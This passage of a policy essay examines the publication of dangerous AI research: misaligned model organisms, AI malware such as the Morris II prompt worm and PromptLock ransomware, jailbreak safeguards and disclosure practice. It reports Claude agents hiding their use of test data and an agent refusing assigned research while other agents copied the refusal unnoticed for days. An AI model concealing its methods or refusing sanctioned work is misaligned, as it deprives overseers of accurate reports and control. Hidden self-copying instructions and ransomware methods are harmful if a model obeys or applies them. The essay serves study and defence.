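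Defenders reply that most of these experiments could not cause the equivalent of a laboratory leak. An altered flu virus is dangerous because it has a new ability and copies itself. A small model that recommends risky investments has a new tendency but no new ability, and it does nothing unless someone runs it. This reply is convincing for emergent misalignment but weaker for models that researchers train to withstand interrogation, because concealment is an ability that a malicious developer would want.

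A second reply is that a novel pathogen would probably never exist if nobody made it, whereas companies are building powerful AI systems with or without this research, and some may turn out to be misaligned. This argument resembles the American rule that an altered bird flu virus must be one that could evolve naturally. Research on emergent misalignment would meet a similar rule for AI, because bad advice could easily end up in training data by accident.

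The reassurances that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2023 have also weakened, because they relied partly on the models being too weak to do serious harm. In 2026, Treutlein and colleagues built their saboteurs at Anthropic from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company's software. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code and monitor other AI agents, so a model like that could do real damage if someone put it to work by mistake. The argument for starting early was that models were still weak, so research on stronger models calls for stricter containment.

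The other reassurance was that nobody would release the models, but researchers have since released dozens. Most so far have been small or medium-sized, with traits of little use to a criminal, such as flattering people or putting chocolate in recipes. The releases let researchers outside the large companies test detection methods that they would otherwise have to take on trust. The software for producing new models that do not confess is harder to judge. Its basic idea, to train a model on the questions that made it confess, is fairly obvious, so publication probably taught capable attackers little. But the software saves work for less capable attackers, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that the strongest version defeated most of their own tools. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standard, the software has the weakest case for publication of any part of the release.

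By 2025 the method had become routine despite these objections. Anthropic's list of its alignment research for November 2025 includes a collection of dishonest models for testing lie detection. Researchers have since begun to give the work to AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes Claude agents that devised ways to correct faults such as deception and flattery, and did no better when people supplied the initial ideas. Some of the agents cheated, for instance by hiding that they had used test data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that AI can also automate the creation of misaligned models.

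The people running a dangerous laboratory experiment normally know what is happening in it, but automation weakens that protection. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts an Anthropic stress test in which a Claude agent refused to invent new techniques for making models misaligned, and other agents that shared its notebook then refused too. The usual measurements looked normal, and the human researchers did not notice the refusals for three days.

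## AI malware made by researchers and by criminals, 2023 to 2026

Most model organisms have traits that no criminal would want. Malware is a better test of whether harmful designs will serve as blueprints, because criminals have an obvious use for it and security companies constantly search for new examples.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 someone gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and posted the results on YouTube. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that makes a language model prompt itself repeatedly to pursue a goal. It ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

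According to Futurism, ChaosGPT produced a plan to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them, and work them into its long-term planning. Its search led to the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear weapon, and it tweeted about it. It also tried to recruit a second GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace. Vice (2023) observed that ChaosGPT could do little more than use Google and tweet.

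ChaosGPT may have been a joke, but if its maker meant the goal seriously, it was a malevolent AI. The maker needed no research into malevolent design to create it, and only had to give a general-purpose agent a harmful goal. It failed because it lacked the intelligence and the means to carry out its plan, and a paper on harmful designs would have supplied neither. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* connected the episode with the unilateralist's curse, since a single person could cause harm by giving such an instruction to a capable enough system. That is a reason to worry more about who has access to powerful systems than about who has read papers on harmful designs.

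### WormGPT and its successors

Criminals soon began to sell their own chatbots. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes it as a model that criminals developed to write convincing fraudulent emails and malicious code. There is little reliable evidence of what it was built on or how well it worked, and its sellers had good reason to exaggerate.

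There is better evidence about a later product, Xanthorox. Its sellers advertised a custom-made, self-hosted AI that could generate malware and ransomware by itself. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox was actually several open-source programs combined with commercial models, including Google's Gemini. After investigating, Google disabled the accounts involved.

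The researchers concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. Their survey of underground forums the previous year had found a market much like the legitimate one, with free versions supported by advertising and subscriptions for extra features. Almost every notable product was advertised as helping with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Customers could not be sure of getting what was advertised. In 2026 Anthropic discovered a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

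People who cannot train a model would gain little from a paper on how to train a malevolent one, but much more from a finished model they could download. This is the product hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

### A prompt that copies itself

In 2024 Ben Nassi and colleagues demonstrated Morris II, a worm made of text that targeted an email assistant that stores incoming messages and uses them to draft replies. A message containing hidden instructions could make the assistant copy those instructions, along with private information, into its outgoing email, so that the next assistant to process the email would do the same.

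Researchers tested the worm in a closed system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The recipient doesn't have to click anything, but the attack works only if the assistant automatically stores, retrieves and acts on the hostile message. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible, but it gave no evidence that one was spreading through public email.

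Other researchers have built on the work. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on an open model released well after the original experiment. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a later demonstration, AgentHopper, that extended the idea of an AI worm to programmers' coding assistants. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites the email worm as a predecessor, but its own prototype works differently. It uses a language model to devise an attack for each computer it reaches, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. The researchers ran it only in a contained virtual network.

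Criminals have used hidden instructions too. In a case Anthropic investigated, a Russian-speaking group used them to make an AI company's testing system reveal its credentials. But there seems to be no public report of criminals releasing a prompt that copies itself from one email assistant to another.

In the team's next project, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that hidden instructions in calendar invitations and similar material could take control of Google's AI assistant. They gave Google video recordings of 14 threats and agreed to wait 90 days, and Google protected its users before the results came out. Google still called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, the word Intel had used in 2001 to dismiss a flaw it had not seen demonstrated.

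### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program was an academic prototype from New York University.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without human help. Their program contained written instructions instead of ready-made attack code. A model turned these into code on the victim's computer, so the code differed each time. The program surveyed the computer, picked out valuable files, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note that addressed the victim by name.

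The researchers tested two open models from OpenAI on simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The models identified 63% to 96% of the sensitive files, and did worst on the controller, where the important files were not obviously private. The smaller model implemented the specified encryption correctly in only one of eight cases, while the larger one always succeeded. In a separate case study, the larger model refused to extract private information, but the attack went ahead with a less personal ransom note. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at commercial prices.

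The prototype left out much of what a real attack needs. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to the computer, and they gave the program no way to spread to other computers and no advanced methods to evade detection. They recommended that defenders monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files, and control which programs may contact AI services.

During final testing, the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that scans suspicious files. Security companies search the site for new threats, and ESET found the program there. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. The team had not clearly marked the files as academic work.

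The mistake came to light when the researchers recognised their program in the news and contacted ESET, which published a correction on 3 September. ESET had been wrong about where the program came from, but some later coverage made the error sound worse than it was. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET had taken the files for the work of malicious actors. But ESET's description of the program was largely right. It had told CyberScoop at the time that the program looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, and ESET (2025) said that nobody had seen it in an actual attack.

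Md Raz, the lead author, called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences. The upload also exposed a gap in the team's containment. Raz and colleagues withheld many of the scripts and records from their tests, and wrote that they had released no usable ransomware. iTnews reported that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. But ESET obtained seven samples of the program, which contained the written instructions. Uploading a prototype to a site that shares files with security companies is a limited form of publication, even if the uploader only wants to test it.

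In 2025, ESET did not know whom to call about the program. A label with the university's name and telephone number would have let ESET check the program's origin before announcing it. A security company must be able to confirm such a label with the institution, because a criminal could add a false one to real malware. Aycock and Barker had worried about the reverse problem in 2004, that they might not reach the right people at antivirus companies if a student's virus escaped.

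Mislabelled prototypes also distort the evidence about attackers. Anyone who counted PromptLock as criminal malware would have taken the researchers' own program as evidence that criminals were already doing what the researchers warned about. Two months after ESET's correction, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed PromptLock among the year's new malware, as an experimental proof of concept, without mentioning that it came from a university. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classified it more usefully, as a hazard that had not yet caused harm.

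In the same month as ESET's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its commercial programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

### What attackers rely on

Attackers had built malware that queried a language model before the New York University paper appeared. In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using such a program, PromptSteal, against targets in Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator and queried an open model for commands to collect the victim's documents. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes another program, MalTerminal, which the security company SentinelOne found by searching VirusTotal. MalTerminal may be older than PromptSteal.

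APT28 therefore cannot have learned the method from the paper, but it might have learned it from earlier research. In 2023, the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that used a language model to write code for recording a victim's keystrokes. The idea was also fairly obvious to anyone who had seen a chatbot write code.

Attackers now use AI for far more than generating a few commands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Russian spies had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used AI to break into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Anthropic concluded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords,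 unpatched equipment and phishing, and AI let them work faster and with fewer people. They used Anthropic's general-purpose models, though not the most capable ones.

The attackers used no new techniques, but they did find new flaws of familiar kinds. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to search security products for flaws and found several that nobody had reported.

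OpenAI's 2026 reports on propaganda were also about people who used its ordinary service. Across all three companies, attackers usually start with a general-purpose model, and no attacker is known to have followed an academic design for a malevolent AI.

But attackers do reuse a good deal of public security work. The clearest cases are in Anthropic's report and the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

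| Public material | What attackers did with it | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| An archive of over 85,000 software flaws found between 2010 and 2016 | Experimented with it as reference material to help AI find new flaws | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Published flaws and proofs of concept | A North Korean group sent thousands of prompts to analyse the flaws and check the exploits | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
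| Flaws reported to companies for rewards | An extortionist apparently collected the reports to study possible targets | Anthropic |
| AI agents for security testing, such as PentAGI | Criminals and a hacktivist used them, or programs derived from them, in attacks | Anthropic |

In 2010 a researcher could reasonably expect a published flaw to become harmless once everyone had installed the patch. Attackers can now give a model thousands of old published flaws as examples of programmers' mistakes, which may help it find new ones. Defenders can use the same examples to find the new flaws first, so the net effect is unclear, but a published flaw is still of some use to attackers after it is patched.

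The testing agents are the closest modern equivalent of Hidden Tear, the ransomware program that Sen published for teaching. People can download and use them with little modification. They are easier to justify than Hidden Tear was, because organisations use such tools to find their own weaknesses.

### Why attackers' sources are hard to trace

Criminals are not known to have copied an academic AI prototype, but that is reassuring only if investigators would have noticed. Sen's code was easy to recognise because criminals had copied it into their programs. An attacker who reads a paper and writes his own program leaves no copied code for investigators to find.

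A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence may mean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker drew on a published paper. If he did, investigators have a 10% chance of discovering it, and they never report a connection that does not exist. If their report mentions no paper, the chance that he used one becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The lack of reports has hardly changed the estimate. If he would instead have copied code that investigators recognise 90% of the time, the same lack of reports would reduce the chance to about 9%. The record is therefore much better evidence that criminals have not copied academic programs than that they have not borrowed academic ideas.

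More reports from AI companies do not help much if they all lack the same information. The companies can see what people ask their models, but not what those people read beforehand or what attackers do with open models on their own computers. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so the cases are not a representative sample of attacks.

Investigators often have to infer whether an attacker used AI. In 2026 Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google was highly confident that AI had helped them, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Such clues can suggest that a model wrote the code, but investigators cannot tell from them what the model was trained on. An attacker might get a published technique from a model trained on security papers without having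 heard of the research.

### What attackers would have had anyway

These cases differ greatly in how likely attackers were to have the technique without the published research. For malware that consults a language model, the likelihood was high, since Russian hackers were using it two months before Raz and colleagues published. Their paper probably taught capable attackers little, but its evidence that the method was cheap and workable may have interested less capable ones.

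Attackers are less likely to have managed without published work when that work is a ready-made tool. Anthropic observed some groups building their own systems for automated attacks, while a hacktivist and others used public tools. The builders would have managed without the public tools, but the others would have needed more time or skill. Shevlane and Dafoe predicted this pattern.

The self-copying email prompt is the hardest case to judge. Attackers do not appear to have had the technique before Nassi and colleagues described it, so publishing it could have given them something new. They do not appear to have used it since, perhaps because stolen passwords still work well enough, but they may start if email assistants become more common and ordinary attacks become harder.

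Better general-purpose models help attackers work out methods for themselves, which makes any one publication less important. But they also help people with little skill turn a published description into a working program, so more people can benefit from it. Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. A researcher who publishes a method but withholds the code can no longer assume that writing the code will be much of an obstacle.

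## Publishing the finding but restricting the details, 2022 to 2026

Researchers and companies still often announce a dangerous finding but withhold the details, much as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages, even though capable AI makes missing details easier to fill in. They hope to warn defenders while leaving attackers to work out some of the details themselves. Three cases since 2022 suggest that this works best when someone can fix the problem before the announcement.

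### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to explain how people could misuse AI in its field. The company's scientists had never considered the question, even though they had worked on Ebola and nerve poisons.

In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described an experiment with their existing program, which proposed new molecules and scored them with models that predict a molecule's effects on the body. The program normally penalised predicted toxicity, but for a conference they made it reward toxicity instead. They reported that in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training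 data, and the models predicted that others would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Yampolskiy had imagined almost the same case in 2015, with a hacker reversing a sign in a medical AI. Urbina and colleagues did it only on a computer, and nobody made any of the molecules.

The team published the result, the general idea and the time it took. They withheld the details of their approach but let the journal's reviewers see them. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author, later said in a talk that the Swiss laboratory that runs the conference had approved the paper before the team submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers had then cut further details. Several people outside the team therefore helped decide what to withhold, which Pistono and Yampolskiy had not asked for in 2016.

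The main reason for publishing was that other drug designers were probably just as unprepared. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, King's College London, called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

The details the researchers withheld were probably not the most dangerous part. Their program was similar to software that anyone could download, and they had trained it on a public database. The paper disclosed the central idea, which was to reverse the program's objective, and a competent specialist could have worked out much of the rest. Withholding the method therefore reduced the data hazard but had little effect on the idea hazard. The paper also drew worldwide press coverage, so any attention hazard was large. That coverage also reached people who could act on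 the warning, and by Ekins's account White House officials took an interest within the month.

Most critics thought the paper exaggerated the danger. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and said the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Kosal, a researcher interviewed for *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, pointed out an attacker would still have to make the chemical and handle it safely. This is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones that nobody has studied.

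If Kosal is right, publishing the finding carried little risk, but there was also less to warn about. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, observed that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted, because nobody tested them.

Ekins remained uncertain about the publication. In his slides, he credits it with getting more people to think about misuse, then asks whether it should have happened at all. He also advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work. The researchers already have the dangerous list on their own computers by the time a journal decides what to cut.

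He and his co-authors also proposed remedies, including ethics training and limiting access to AI tools through a waiting list or a controlled online service. All of these depend on many organisations changing their habits, rather than on one company issuing a patch. It is hard to tell whether the warning made anyone safer.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Other researchers found a weakness in biological security that a few companies could fix. Laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, many of which check each order against known dangerous proteins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the project, calls DNA synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical one. AI protein design tools can rewrite a protein so that it no longer closely resembles the original but may still work, and screening software might miss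 it.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues redesigned a well-known toxin while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA suppliers, and almost all the sequences passed the screening. At the workshop, an official from the US National Security Council held up their paper and told them they probably did not want to distribute it.

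They and a larger group spent the next two years measuring and fixing the problem. Heise online's *Study* reports that the group used freely available AI to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and tested four commercial screening systems on them. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The group then developed and deployed patches before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

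Wittmann and colleagues reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. On average, the updated systems missed about 3% of these. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, without making the proteins, so the figure is only an estimate of the remaining danger.

This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The finders knew whom to warn, the suppliers could update their software centrally, and the public learned of the flaw after it was fixed. Secrecy was also needed only until suppliers installed the patch, because a published account of the flaw is much less useful to an attacker after that.

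The published paper still left out some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access to them. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and how they plan to use the material, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The material is sorted into several tiers by how dangerous it is, so a researcher who needs only the less sensitive data does not also receive the most hazardous code. Approved users sign an agreement not to share what they receive.

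American advisers had wanted something similar for the bird flu papers in 2011, but reversed their advice before anyone used it. An outside body also saves researchers from having to check applicants themselves, which Zellers had disliked doing for Grover. But a scientist who doubts the results must now ask permission to check them, and a committee can be slow or too cautious.

The repair covers only part of the problem. Some machines let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a supplier. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, one of the researchers, said that a 2023 American executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers too. Screening software also cannot compare an order with a protein that nobody has recognised as dangerous, and an expert consulted by the Science Media Centre thought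 the harder task would be to predict dangerous proteins that do not exist yet.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same general approach to a whole AI model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

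Anthropic published test results, a general description of the model and technical details of some flaws that developers had already patched. It gave access to the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic decided this itself, though it was also talking to American officials. It promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

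For flaws that still needed a patch, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. It is practically impossible to reconstruct a long document from a good hash, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the hash matches. Anthropic can therefore prove later what it had written down in April without telling attackers in the meantime. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had imagined that institutions might hold back a discovery while still crediting its discoverer, and hashes achieve part of this without an institution. However, a hash cannot show that a flaw is real until somebody reveals the details.

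Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much people had helped it. But the British government's AI Security Institute did get to test it. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

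In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, and combined about 15 standard tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In one of the British institute's simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

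The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already examined with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools, but it raised few false alarms elsewhere, which saves people time.

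Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. If other models were already good at finding flaws, withholding this one did little to stop attackers from finding them. It did more to keep attackers from turning flaws into working attacks, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at that. Defenders most needed a model that could find flaws, but one that could also exploit them helped, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

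### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People still had to confirm and report each flaw, then write and distribute a patch, and this work was now slower than finding the flaws.

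The speed of repairs limits what restriction can achieve. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 40 a day, and attackers acquire an equally good model after 180 days. Defenders will have repaired 7,200 flaws by then, leaving 2,800 open. A better model for finding flaws would not help, since defenders already know of more than they can repair in time. If they could repair 80 a day, they would finish in 125 days. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it had begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

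In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. The company may have finished safeguards that were already nearly ready, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether the danger had changed or only the company's view of it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how soon Anthropic had begun selling a public version of such a model after restricting access to a handful of organisations.

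Fable 5 restricts particular uses instead of particular people. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and pass requests about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, though some of the redirected requests are harmless. Approved defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. People outside the company spent more than 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The British institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

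According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), American officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

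Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others could check the finding because it concerned models already on sale. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming work. The government lifted its controls on 30 June.

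By October, Anthropic had introduced three tiers of access, and security professionals could apply for whichever suited their work. Each tier included the company's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks.

### Who is inside

Restricting access protects the people who receive it first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. This was roughly true of the launch partners, though the wider group was more varied. One defense of the choice is that a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than a flaw in a small company's software. Everyone who installs the patch benefits, even without access to the model.

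However, many organisations also write their own software, which Glasswing's partners will not check. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of those. The June suspension also divided access by country. By the end of the month, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations but not to partners elsewhere.

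A restriction can also serve both safety and commercial interests. One of Fable 5's classifiers looks for attempts at distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic argued that distillation could spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards. Distillation could also help competitors, so the company would have reason to prevent it even if it posed no danger. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, but when both motives are real, an outsider cannot easily tell how much each one influenced the decision.

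### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, show how difficult it can be to separate a finding from its details. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the acceleration.

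Readers could see these conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss more serious because another expert might have reached a different one.

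METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. METR could also publish a conclusion unwelcome to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

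On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

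Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's request separates whether to publish the evidence from whether to show it to legislators in confidence, two questions that the word "secrecy" tends to combine. If the danger is that rival developers will read the evidence, giving a few legislators a confidential copy preserves most of the protection, although the copy could leak and members of Parliament might need technical help to interpret it. Byrne had not yet proposed a confidential reading when Anthropic wrote its letter, so the letter gave no separate reason for refusing one.

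Outside testing also depends on the company's consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. An institute's favourable test of one model cannot reassure the public about a later model the institute never received.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers redact required safety documents to protect trade secrets, security or the public. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years, but the law does not give outside researchers a right to read it. These rules resemble METR's agreement with Anthropic, except that METR had already seen the evidence.

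### Reporting flaws in AI systems

The dispute over Fable 5 also showed that there was no agreed procedure for someone who finds a way around an AI system's safeguards. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed one a year earlier in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to report flaws on a standard form and follow common rules while testing. They asked companies to accept reports about a wide range of problems and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Without such a promise, a researcher who breaks an AI company's terms of use may keep quiet, as Niels Ferguson did about Intel's encryption.

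Longpre and colleagues also proposed a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. Such a system matters more for AI than for most software, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others. If the finder tells only one company, that company may fix its own model and publish the finding, leaving other companies' models exposed.

After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each technique on four criteria.

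| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Ease of discovery | It requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

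The first criterion is a version of counterfactual possession, and the Amazon technique would score low on it. Under the last criterion, a researcher who publishes a jailbreak raises its score by making it easier to find, which gives her a reason to tell the company first. However, the companies that sell the models are drafting the scale, and a low score may save them from an expensive suspension. Independent scorers would make the scale more credible.

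Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5, and promised to share significant ones with the American government. An executive order of 2 June had established a clearinghouse where government agencies handle software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said it would take part.

Conferences have moved more cautiously. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors who release data or models with a high risk of misuse to describe their safeguards, such as limits on access. Authors therefore have to consider safeguards, but usually after they have built the system, and they largely choose the safeguards themselves.

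None of these procedures makes clear whom to warn about a general design for a malevolent AI, because they all depend on the flaw being in a product whose maker can respond.
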